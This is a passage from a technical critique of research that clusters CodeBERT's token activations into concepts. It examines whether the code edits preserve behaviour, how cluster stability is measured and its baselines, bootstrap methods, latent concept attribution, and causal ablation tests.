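Reordering and insertion both move existing tokens to new positions. CodeBERT adds a vector for each position before the first layer, so moving a token can change its activation even if its grammatical role stays the same. A researcher could measure this effect separately by starting every program with a comment of the same length as the inserted statements. The comment would shift the later tokens without changing any statement, although its words would also add some context.

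### Do the edits preserve behaviour?

The CSI of an edit is evidence of robustness only if the program still does the same thing afterwards. Reordering is the most doubtful case. Consider two Java statements that run when `total` is 1:

`total = total + 5;`

`total = total * 2;`

The result is 12 in this order but 7 in the reverse order. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) therefore reorders statements only within a basic block (a stretch of code without branches) and only if no statement depends on data from another. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) similarly swaps two independent statements in a basic block.

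Sharma and colleagues call their edit "Statement Order Randomization" and do not mention checking for dependencies between statements. If they shuffled statements freely, many of the edited programs would compute something else or fail to compile. A model that represents what a program does should then produce different activations, so the CSI of 0.469 would not be a sign of weakness.

Other edits carry similar risks. Moving a variable's declaration out of a loop can let the variable keep its value between iterations. Instrumentation that prints text changes the program's output. A Java `switch` continues into the next case unless a `break` stops it, and a careless conversion to `if` statements loses this behaviour. Java also has no explicit pointers, so the edit that introduces them is another reason to doubt that the sample contained only Java.

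Such mistakes are common in published tools. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 94 edits that 28 publications had described as preserving behaviour. They implemented 39 of these from four shared code repositories, applied them to C and C++ functions, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. Of the 39 edits, 23 changed what the code did. The other 16 may still contain errors that such a small check missed.

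For CodeNet, a researcher could run each accepted submission before and after the edit on the same inputs and keep only the programs whose output stays the same. This would remove many faulty edits, though it would not prove that the two versions are equivalent. Submissions that do not compile can't be checked this way and belong in a separate analysis.

Even correct edits can affect a model considerably. When Hort and colleagues tested two models that detect security flaws, the 16 remaining edits changed the predictions in 49 per cent of cases. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) found that older models also changed their output after small edits such as renaming variables or swapping independent statements. It would therefore be unsurprising if clusters moved somewhat.

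### Matching tokens after an edit

To compare clusters, the researcher must decide which token after the edit corresponds to which token before it. If `total` becomes `v1`, a comparison by spelling counts `total` as lost and `v1` as new, even if the model gives both the same activation. If the edit renames two of the ten different names in a cluster that is otherwise unchanged, the old and new versions share eight of twelve distinct names, a similarity of 0.67. The CSI would then be 0.33, close to the published value for renaming, even though every token stayed in the same cluster.

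Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they matched renamed tokens. If they had renamed every identifier and compared spellings, the CSI would probably be much higher than 0.325, since clusters containing only variable names would share no tokens with their earlier versions. They may have mapped the new names back to the old ones, or renamed only some identifiers.

It is also unclear whether they counted every occurrence of a token or only distinct spellings, since "unique tokens" in their definition could mean either. Suppose a cluster contains 300 occurrences each of `<`, `==` and `!=`, and 299 of the `<` occurrences leave it. The similarity is 1 if we count spellings, because all three remain, but 0.67 if we count occurrences, because only 601 of the 900 remain.

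The safest method is to give each token occurrence a unique ID before the edit and keep that ID when the token is renamed or moved. The comparison then includes only tokens that exist in both versions.

Renaming variables can also affect the frequency filter. Some studies that Hort and colleagues reviewed rename variables to numbered forms such as `VAR_1`, which could recur in almost every program and exceed the filter's limit. The filter would then remove those names, so the edit would change which tokens enter the clustering as well as their activations. Choosing the tokens from the unedited code and keeping the same ones after the edit avoids this.

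### The headline average

The abstract of the main study gives an average CSI of 0.288 for edits that preserve behaviour. This figure averages all 14 rows in the published table, but three of those rows are fine-tuned models, which are not edits. The 11 edits alone average 0.312, or 0.343 without the one that scored exactly zero.

Substituting canonical identifiers gave a CSI of zero, which requires all 350 clusters to keep exactly the same members. If the edit had changed even a few hundred activations slightly, some token near a boundary would probably have changed cluster. Perhaps the code already used the canonical names, or the edit failed to run. In either case, the zero would not be evidence of robustness.

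The fine-tuned models have even stranger scores. The model trained on syntax tags has a CSI of 0.606, while those trained on compile-error detection and language classification both score exactly zero. If the baseline was the original model, these zeros mean that training left every cluster unchanged. But fewer of CodeBERT's clusters matched a syntax tag after training on compile errors, which could not happen if the clusters and tags stayed the same. The clusters for language classification came from different code, so they could not match the baseline's either. Sharma and colleagues may have accidentally compared each of these two clusterings with itself.

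### The missing comparison

Sharma and colleagues report a CSI of 0.325 after renaming identifiers, but they do not report the CSI between two runs on unedited code. K-Means depends on its random start, so some clusters would change even if nobody edited anything. Without that baseline, the 0.325 does not show how much of the change comes from renaming. Renaming would add very little if two runs on unedited code had a CSI of 0.30, but it would have a large effect if they had a CSI of 0.05.

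Some scores in the table suggest that this background level is not small. Minimal changes of case have a slightly higher CSI than renaming, although they presumably alter the code much less, which would make sense if most of both scores came from K-Means. The score of 0.301 for replacing `switch` statements also suggests this if few contest programs contain them, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how many programs each edit changed. But negating Boolean expressions scores only 0.232, and the background could hardly be much higher than that if all the comparisons worked in the same way and the background varied little between runs.

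The exact zeros suggest that the researchers used the same random seed each time, since different starting centres would be unlikely to reproduce all 350 clusters. Even with a fixed seed, a small change in the data can lead K-Means to a different solution. If the software picks its starting centres by row number, inserting a statement shifts the rows, so the same seed selects different tokens. The two insertion edits would then in effect get new random starts, which might contribute to their high scores.

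### Supplying it with repeated starts

A researcher could cluster the unedited code from 20 random starts and compute the CSI for all 190 pairs of runs. The average is the background level, and the spread shows how much a single CSI can vary by chance. The researcher would then cluster the edited code from 20 random starts and compute the CSI between each edited run and each unedited run. The edit has a measurable effect if these CSIs are clearly higher than those between runs on the same version of the code. Each run appears in many pairs, so the values are not independent, and a suitable significance test would shuffle the labels "edited" and "unedited" among the 40 runs and repeat the comparison.

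A researcher can also measure the edit's effect without clustering again, by keeping the original centres, assigning each edited token to the nearest one, and counting how many tokens change cluster. Random starts then don't affect the result. The count measures how far the activations have moved, but clustering again is still needed to test whether K-Means would find the same groups in the edited code.

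*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) shows that K-Means results can depend on the random start even with few clusters. It sorts the reasoning of language models into four groups, then repeats the clustering from 50 random starts and uses the Hungarian algorithm to match each result to the original. In 42 of the 50 runs, the reasoning of a model left out of the clustering fell mainly into the same group as before. In the other eight it fell mainly into a different group, so a single rerun could have given the wrong impression of how stable this finding was.

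Clusterings with more groups may be less stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the features of a sparse autoencoder depend on its random seed, and that smaller autoencoders trained on the same model tend to share more features between seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), autoencoders with only 15 features shared an average of 93 per cent of them across five seeds, compared with about 30 per cent reported for large ones. These studies matched features rather than clusters, and used cosine rather than Jaccard similarity, but the difference between small and large autoencoders is still a good reason to measure the background level at K = 350 instead of using one from a study with fewer groups.

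### Bootstrap samples, cluster by cluster

To test whether a cluster depends on particular programs, which repeated starts cannot show, the researcher draws a bootstrap sample. This is a random sample of the same size as the original in which items can occur more than once. Each sample contains about 63 per cent of the original items. The model doesn't have to run again, because each program's activations are the same in every sample.

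The researcher should resample whole contest problems, not single tokens. If the researcher drew tokens, each sample would contain about 63 per cent of the tokens from almost every program, so a cluster of names from one problem description would keep reappearing. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) calls the result of changing the data too little "trivial stability". Changing the data too much, for example by taking very small samples, can destroy the structure that the researcher is looking for. Prediction strength, which compares two halves of the data, has the same requirement.

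Hennig (2007) observed that one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. An average similarity of 0.675 could mean that every cluster kept most of its members, or that 236 of the 350 clusters reappeared unchanged and the other 114 disappeared. Sharma and colleagues report only averages, so readers can't tell whether the cluster of `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` survived any of the edits.

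Hennig scores each cluster separately. For every bootstrap sample, the researcher restricts the original cluster to the tokens in the sample, finds the most similar new cluster, and records their Jaccard similarity. The average over many samples is the cluster's stability. Two original clusters can match the same new cluster, so this method penalizes merges less than the CSI does.

R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual for Hennig's software, recommends 100 samples and gives a guide to the averages:

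| Average similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | What a valid, stable cluster should generally reach |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Perhaps a pattern, but its exact members are very doubtful |
| Below 0.60 | Not to be trusted |

The guide applies to bootstrap samples and single clusters, so it isn't a firm standard for judging the edits. As a rough comparison, renaming falls in its doubtful range, and reordering and both kinds of insertion fall below 0.60.

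*Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) divides 8,808 urban areas into 17 clusters with K-Means and repeats the analysis on 100 bootstrap samples. Eleven of the 17 have an average similarity above 0.70. Because the study's Hungarian matching fails for the smallest clusters in a few samples, it also reports medians, which a few failures affect less. Only four clusters remain stable when the researchers also change the clustering method. A cluster of code tokens could likewise appear in every bootstrap sample and still depend on the choice of K-Means.

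It helps to test each source of variation separately. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders on models of images and text, varying first the random seed and then the mixture of images and text in the data. The concepts with the highest energy, a measure of how strongly a concept is active overall, were stable in both tests. For code, each bootstrap run changes both the sample and the random start, so its results need to be compared with those from repeated starts on the full sample.

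### Comparing clusters between models

The CSI can also be used to compare two models, as long as both process the same programs. The vectors of CodeBERT and UniXcoder have different meanings, but the parser's tokens are the same, so a researcher can cluster each model's activations separately and compare which tokens share a cluster. This is a stricter test than comparing semantic labels, because both models could have clusters labelled "mathematical operations" that contain largely different tokens.

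The comparison also needs a baseline of groups based on spelling alone. If CodeBERT's clusters resemble UniXcoder's no more than they resemble these groups, the models need not share any abstract concept. Differences between models are also hard to interpret without measuring how much each model's clusters change from one start to the next, since a model with unstable clusters can't match another model closely.

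### Why a stable cluster may not be a concept

An algorithm that puts every token in one cluster is perfectly stable but uninformative. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved a more general result for algorithms that minimize a quantity such as J, the total squared distance in K-Means. If only one clustering minimizes that quantity, the algorithm becomes stable as the sample grows, whether or not the number of clusters is right.

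In one of their examples, points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no groups. For any K, the best division into K clusters is K intervals of equal length. There is only one such division, so an ideal K-Means returns it every time.

In another example, half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. A researcher runs K-Means with three clusters, although there are only two groups. The algorithm can place its centres at 2, 13 and 15, or at 1, 3 and 14. Both solutions are equally good, so the result varies between samples, and the instability shows that three is the wrong number. But if the right-hand group has slightly more points, splitting that group is better, and with enough data the algorithm returns the same three clusters every time. Real activations are unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, so a stable result is poor evidence that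 K is right.

von Luxburg argues that this conclusion depends partly on the ideal algorithm. Actual K-Means starts from random centres, and when groups are well separated, a centre tends to stay in the group where it starts. With two groups and three centres, whichever group happens to receive two centres gets split. The result then varies between starts even if the groups are not symmetric, which helps to detect a K that is too large. The proof covers only simple cases and requires at least one starting centre in each group. If K is too small, the clusters may still be stable.

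Keeping the best of ten starts, as Hawasly and colleagues did, brings K-Means closer to the ideal algorithm, so it may make a wrong K look more stable. Reporting the individual runs as well shows how much the clusters vary between starts.

Instability also tends to rise with K, even in data without groups, so a CSI at K = 350 is not directly comparable with one at K = 50. One correction is to shuffle the values of each dimension separately among the tokens, cluster the shuffled data in the same way, and divide the real instability by the shuffled one. A ratio near 1 means that the real clusters are no more stable than clusters in data whose dimensions are unrelated. In von Luxburg's experience, such corrections often make no difference, though she had not studied this thoroughly. Another problem with activations is that a dimension with very large values keeps its spread after shuffling and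 could produce stable clusters in both versions.

Clusters can also be stable because their tokens are spelled the same, which has little to do with concepts. Semicolons, for example, are likely to stay together in any sample and after almost any edit. It can also be a mistake to dismiss an unstable cluster, because when a token's uses vary gradually, the boundaries between them may shift from run to run even though the model represents the variation consistently.

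For this reason, a low CSI should not be the goal for every cluster and edit. If the label "names ending in 1" is right, the cluster of `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1` should break up when the names lose their final digit, but a cluster of loop counters should survive the same edit. Before running the test, a researcher could use each label to predict which edits the cluster should survive and which should break it up, write these predictions down, and then compare them with the cluster's own similarity scores and their background level.

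## Testing whether clusters explain the model's predictions

A cluster can match a syntax tag, have an obvious name and reappear in every run even though the model doesn't use it. For example, CodeBERT might place `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` close together because they occur in similar code, but a version fine-tuned to recognise programming languages might base its answers on dollar signs and semicolons. To connect a cluster with a prediction, researchers have to find the tokens that influenced the prediction, look up their clusters, and check whether the output depends on the property that the cluster represents. Sharma and colleagues did the first two steps for code, but not the third.

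### From a prediction to a cluster

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues developed latent concept attribution for English text in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, and Sharma and colleagues adapted it to code. We can follow its four steps for a PHP program that CodeBERT has correctly classified as PHP.

The first step scores every token of the input with Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. A gradient measures how much the model's score for the predicted class changes when one input number changes slightly. Gradients at the actual input can mislead, because they may all be close to zero when the model is already certain. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

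IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score for the predicted class, xᵢ is one number in the tokens' input vectors, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. The scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the model's score between the baseline and the input. Yu and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline and approximated the integral with 500 steps.

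Suppose the model recognises PHP only when `<` and `?` occur together. For simplicity, represent each token by one number, 2 for `<` and 3 for `?`, and let the PHP score be their product, 6. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, Integrated Gradients gives `<` an attribution of 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3, and `?` also gets 3. If we instead multiplied each number by its ordinary gradient, each token would get 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the PHP score.

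The second step keeps the highest-scoring tokens until their scores add up to at least half of the total. If the program starts with `<?php echo $total;`, the scores might be 0.30 for `<`, 0.25 for `$`, 0.15 for `echo` and 0.30 for all the other tokens combined. The method keeps `<` and `$`, whose scores add up to 0.55. Neither team explains how it treats negative scores, which count against the predicted class. With scores of 5, 4, 3 and −8, the total is 4, so the first token alone is enough. If we ignore the signs, the total is 20 and the token with −8 ranks first.

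In the third step, a logistic regression classifier trained on the clustered tokens, with their cluster numbers as labels, assigns the activation of each remaining token to a cluster. In the example from Sharma and colleagues, it assigns `<` to a cluster of PHP opening tags.

Finally, a language model receives the token, its line of code and the words in the cluster, and describes what they have in common. For the PHP program, it might write that `<` opens a block of PHP code.

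This is easier to understand than a highlighted `<`, but it combines two measurements. Integrated Gradients measures the influence of the whole token, while the cluster shows which other activations resemble the token's. The activation of `<` may also reflect its position at the start of the file or the question mark after it, and none of the four steps tests which of these properties the model used. The classifier would assign `<` to one of the 350 clusters whatever the reason for its influence, so it does not follow, as Sharma and colleagues conclude, that the model selects important tokens for meaningful, generalisable features.

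### The layer and the classifier

A model that classifies whole programs usually computes its answer from a single last-layer vector, which belongs to a special marker at the start of the input. The last-layer activation of any other token, such as `<`, therefore cannot affect the output. The token can influence the prediction only through earlier layers, where attention carries information from it to the start marker. Yu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients selected only the start marker in the last layer of their text classifiers, so they explained predictions at that layer by showing whole sentences whose start markers fell in the same cluster.

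Sharma and colleagues use separate prompts for start markers and ordinary tokens, but do not say which layer the activation of `<` came from. If it came from the last layer, and CodeBERT used the usual kind of classifier, the cluster describes an activation that could not have affected the prediction.

Clusters in late layers may also reflect little more than the model's prediction. Yu and colleagues counted the clusters in which more than 90 per cent of the members came from reviews of one sentiment. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews, there were 141 such clusters out of 400 in layer 8, 352 in layer 9 and 380 in the last layer. Knowing that a review belongs to a cluster of negative reviews explains little about why the model judged it negative. The last layer of a model fine-tuned to recognise programming languages may cluster by language in the same way, so a PHP program could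 end up in a PHP cluster whichever clues the model used.

The logistic regression classifier can also choose the wrong cluster. Yu and colleagues tested it on held-out activations from the last layer of BERT. It chose the right cluster in 84 per cent of cases for a model that tags parts of speech and 68 per cent for a model that classifies reviews. The right cluster was among its top five predictions in 99 and 94 per cent of cases, respectively. Almost a third of the explanations for reviews could therefore show the wrong cluster, though perhaps a similar one.

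The classifier is unnecessary for K-Means, because a token belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. Sharma and colleagues trained one anyway and do not report its accuracy.

### Judgements of explanations for English text

Yu and colleagues asked four annotators to judge 50 explanations, 28 for correct predictions and 22 for wrong ones. The table shows how many received a positive answer after the researchers combined the annotators' judgements.

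| Question | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 28 of 28 | 20 of 22 |
| Does the cluster help to explain the prediction? | 27 of 28 | 17 of 22 |
| Does the language model's text help? | 16 of 28 | 1 of 22 |
| Does this text describe the cluster accurately? | 17 of 28 | 5 of 22 |

The clusters were much more useful than the language model's descriptions of them. For wrong predictions, the language model mostly reported no relation between the input and the cluster, which can be a useful warning. In one example, the classifier labeled a negative review positive, and the review's cluster contained both praise and criticism.

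The language model could give such answers because the researchers had not given it the prediction. When they did, it explained how the input and the cluster supported the predicted label, even when that label was wrong.

In a second test, annotators ranked explanations of 100 predictions by three methods: latent concept attribution, Integrated Gradients alone, and Cockatiel, another method based on concepts. In the combined ranking, latent concept attribution came first or tied for first in 89 per cent of cases. However, the annotators saw its results for three layers and the other methods' results for only one, so they may have preferred it partly because it gave them more information.

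### The user study on code

The annotators in Sharma and colleagues' user study were three researchers who had experience with programming languages. For each example, the annotators saw a piece of code, the token with the highest score, the predicted language, a word cloud of the token's cluster and a language model's explanation. They answered two yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Yes | Fleiss' kappa |
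|---|---|---|
| Does the token by itself indicate the language? | 24.3% | 0.577 |
| Does the cluster help with the prediction? | 48.6% | 0.525 |

Both kappas indicate moderate agreement. If the percentages reflect the annotators' individual answers, all three agreed on about 77 per cent of examples for the first question and 64 per cent for the second, which concerned the cluster's usefulness. The annotators settled their disagreements through discussion.

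According to the abstract, adding concepts improved explanations by 37 percentage points. This can't be the difference between the two rows, which is 24.3 points. The main text describes the 37.0 per cent as additional cases where the token alone was not enough but the cluster helped. The appendix can be read as saying that the cluster helped in 37.0 per cent of the cases where the token was not enough. Those cases were 75.7 per cent of the total, so on that reading the cluster would have helped in only 28.0 per cent of all examples.

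| Share of all examples | Reading of the main text | Reading of the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| The token is enough | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| The token is not enough, but the cluster helps | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| The token is not enough, and the cluster does not help | 38.7% | 47.7% |

Both readings fit the overall figure of 48.6 per cent for the cluster. If the main text is right, the cluster helped in 49 per cent of the cases where the token was not enough and in 48 per cent of those where it was, so its usefulness would be unrelated to whether the token needed explaining. The appendix's reading is even less favourable, because it implies 37 per cent where the token was not enough and 85 per cent where it was. The method is meant to explain tokens that are unclear by themselves, and neither reading shows that clusters are especially good at this.

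The two questions also had different standards, because a token had to indicate the language by itself, while a cluster only had to help. Counting both groups together as "explained" predictions would therefore overstate the benefit, since some clusters may have helped only slightly.

The language model's explanation may have influenced the annotators as well. The model was told the programming language and asked whether the cluster helped to predict it, so the annotators could read its answer to the second question before giving their own. Yu and colleagues had withheld the prediction from their language model to avoid this kind of bias.

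To separate these influences, a new study could show some annotators the cluster without the explanation, and others a wrong cluster with an equally fluent explanation. If annotators found the wrong cluster helpful in 40 per cent of cases, a result of 48.6 per cent for the right one would be weak evidence that the cluster itself helped. The study should also report the number of examples, which Sharma and colleagues do not give. With 100 examples, a result of 37 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

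The user study covers only programming language recognition, where a single opening tag can be enough to identify the language. Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on compile-error detection but found the attributions unstable. Compile errors are difficult for any method that scores tokens. If a semicolon is missing, there is no token to score, so Integrated Gradients has to divide the score among the tokens that are present.

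### Helpful and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used to make its prediction. Annotators can't observe this, so they judge whether an explanation makes sense to them. If a model answers "PHP" because of the dollar signs in the code, and would give the same answer without the opening tag, then an explanation that cites the tag is wrong, even though anyone who knows PHP would find it convincing.

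Faithful explanations can also look unhelpful. If a model recognised a language by the spaces before its brackets, an accurate explanation might show a cluster of brackets that annotators find meaningless. Choosing a method by how helpful people find it could therefore favour clusters that match their expectations over clusters that reveal unexpected patterns the model relies on.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* suggests that the most readable concepts are not always the ones that most influence a model's predictions. It compares three ways of choosing the starting vectors of a codebook for English text: at random, with ordinary K-Means, or with an angle-based version of K-Means. In 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, removing the concepts damaged a classifier most when the starting vectors came from ordinary K-Means. However, language models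 that rated the concepts slightly preferred those from the angle-based version, which won 62.5 per cent of its comparisons, against 58.3 per cent for ordinary K-Means and 25.0 per cent for random starting vectors.

In the same paper's test with film reviews, people had to guess the model's prediction from a word cloud. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation helps, because a misleading cloud should produce wrong guesses, especially when the model itself is wrong. But a cluster can reveal a prediction without having contributed to it.

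### Removing a concept from an activation

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers can change the part of an activation that belongs to the concept, run the rest of the model and measure the change in output. If v is the direction of the concept, such as a cluster's centre, they can subtract the part of the activation h that points along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Almost any change to an activation can affect the output, so the researchers repeat the test with random directions. The concept matters if removing it has a much larger effect than a random change of equal size.

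Yu and colleagues ran a simpler version on RoBERTa. They subtracted the assigned cluster's whole average activation from the start marker's last-layer vector, then computed the model's prediction from the result. For comparison, they repeated this with five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy after a random change | Predictions changed by removing the concept |
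|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% |

The random changes affected fewer than 1 per cent of predictions in every task, so the concepts seem to have a strong effect. The evidence is weaker for the first two tasks, which have two possible answers. Accuracy on these tasks fell to just over 50 per cent and almost half of the predictions changed, which is about what we would expect if the edit had destroyed the vector and the model now gave one answer to every text.

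Subtracting a cluster's average could easily do this, because start markers with the same predicted class can be very similar in the last layer. Suppose the start marker's vector and the average both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.95. Subtracting the average leaves a vector of length √(100 + 100 − 190) ≈ 3.2. A random vector of length 10 is nearly at right angles to the start marker's vector, so subtracting it leaves a vector of length about 14.1 with almost all of the original information. A stricter comparison would subtract the average of another cluster with the same predicted class. If that changed just as many predictions, the effect would not be specific to the assigned concept.

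### Results for clusters and codebooks

The first version of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, from February 2026, compares its codebook with K-Means and agglomerative clustering on three English tasks and four models. The researchers removed each concept's direction from the last-layer vector that represents the text, then measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a separate linear classifier trained on the original vectors. K-Means produced the largest drop in 7 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the codebook in the other 5. In some cases the methods hardly differed; for RoBERTa on news, the drops were all between 66 and 68 per cent. The results for K-Means and the codebook are the best of three random seeds, which gives them an advantage because agglomerative clustering doesn't use random seeds.

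A separate classifier can't show whether the model uses the information, so a later revision of the paper measures changes in the model's own output. Removing the codebook's concepts changed the most predictions in 6 of 12 combinations, compared with 4 for K-Means and 2 for agglomerative clustering. On toxic comments, removing the codebook's concepts changed 13.6 per cent of LLaMA's predictions, while removing those of K-Means changed 3.6 per cent. K-Means did best for BERT on the same task, with 54.3 per cent against 49.8.

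The revision also tests sparse autoencoders by switching off their features directly. In a Gemma model classifying news, switching off the five strongest features changed the model's confidence by 0.229, compared with 0.180 for the codebook. For toxic comments, the autoencoder's features had an effect of only 0.024, compared with 0.130 for the codebook. The best method therefore depends on the model, the task and how the effect is measured. These results all come from English text, so we can't use them to judge Sharma and colleagues' choice of K-Means.

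The published comparisons are between methods and do not include random directions. This matters because language-model activations often share a strong common direction, and removing any cluster's centre may remove part of it too. A method whose centres contain more of this direction could therefore appear to find more important concepts.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* removes the concept assigned to a text's most influential token. As controls, it separately removes a random direction and the directions of other concepts in the same codebook. The table gives the accuracy of a separate classifier in four of the nine combinations that include both controls.

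| Model and task | Nothing removed | Random direction | Other concepts | Assigned concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa, online comments | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, news | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

Removing the assigned concept lowered accuracy more than removing other concepts in eight of the nine combinations, with Qwen on news as the exception. This is better evidence that the specific concept matters than a comparison with random directions alone. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing other concepts lowered accuracy by 26 points and removing a random direction lowered it by only 6, so a researcher who used only the random control would overestimate the effect specific to the assigned concept. Comparing with other concepts is still a fairly weak test,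 because the sampling favoured concepts far from the assigned one. In code, the equivalent would be comparing a cluster of equality operators with variable names, when a comparison with `<` and `>` would be more informative.

The accuracy of 5.9 per cent is strange. Removing information should make the classifier guess, which would give about 50 per cent accuracy with two classes, but it chose the wrong class almost every time. Perhaps positive reviews lost a direction associated with praise and negative reviews lost one associated with criticism, so that each came to resemble the other class. A gentler edit would replace the removed part with its average value over all texts instead of zero. This choice can matter a great deal, as it does for massive activations.

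These figures again come from a separate classifier, which takes RoBERTa's layer 8 vectors as input. RoBERTa itself processes those vectors through four more layers before it makes a prediction. Testing whether RoBERTa depends on the concept would require putting the edited vector back into layer 8 and running the remaining layers.

### A causal test for code

Sharma and colleagues write that concepts make explanations more faithful, but they report no experiment that changed an activation. Other researchers have intervened in code models, using concepts and components found without clustering. Wilam switched off neurons, as did Yin and colleagues, and North and colleagues switched off attention heads. For the `break` statement, Wilam found that switching off a random set of neurons did more specific damage than switching off the selected set, which shows how much a random control matters.

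A similar test for the PHP cluster could use the CodeBERT model that recognises languages. At a middle layer, the researcher would move the activation of `<` from the cluster of opening tags to a cluster of comparison operators:

h′ = h − μ_tag + μ_comparison

Here μ_tag and μ_comparison are the two cluster centres. The researcher runs the remaining layers with the edited activation and records how far the probability of PHP falls. Repeating this with 100 random changes of the same length gives a baseline. If none of them lowers the probability as much, the result has about a 1 per cent probability of being due to chance. Moving `<` to several unrelated clusters would test whether any departure from the tag cluster has the same effect.

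If the probability hardly changes, the model may still use the opening tag, because other clues in PHP code, such as dollar signs and `echo`, may be enough for the right answer. The researcher could remove these clues from the code or edit several activations together. Another option that would avoid the problem is the reverse edit, which moves the activation of the `<` in a Java comparison into the tag cluster. This should raise the probability of PHP if the model relies on the tag concept.

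Decoders such as DeepSeek-Coder allow more detailed tests, because they predict the next token at every position. In Java, `null` can follow `==` but makes no sense after `<`. If a model uses separate concepts for equality and order, moving the activation of `<` in `if (count <` towards the equality cluster should make `null` more likely as the next token. This should affect tokens such as `limit` much less, because they can follow either operator.
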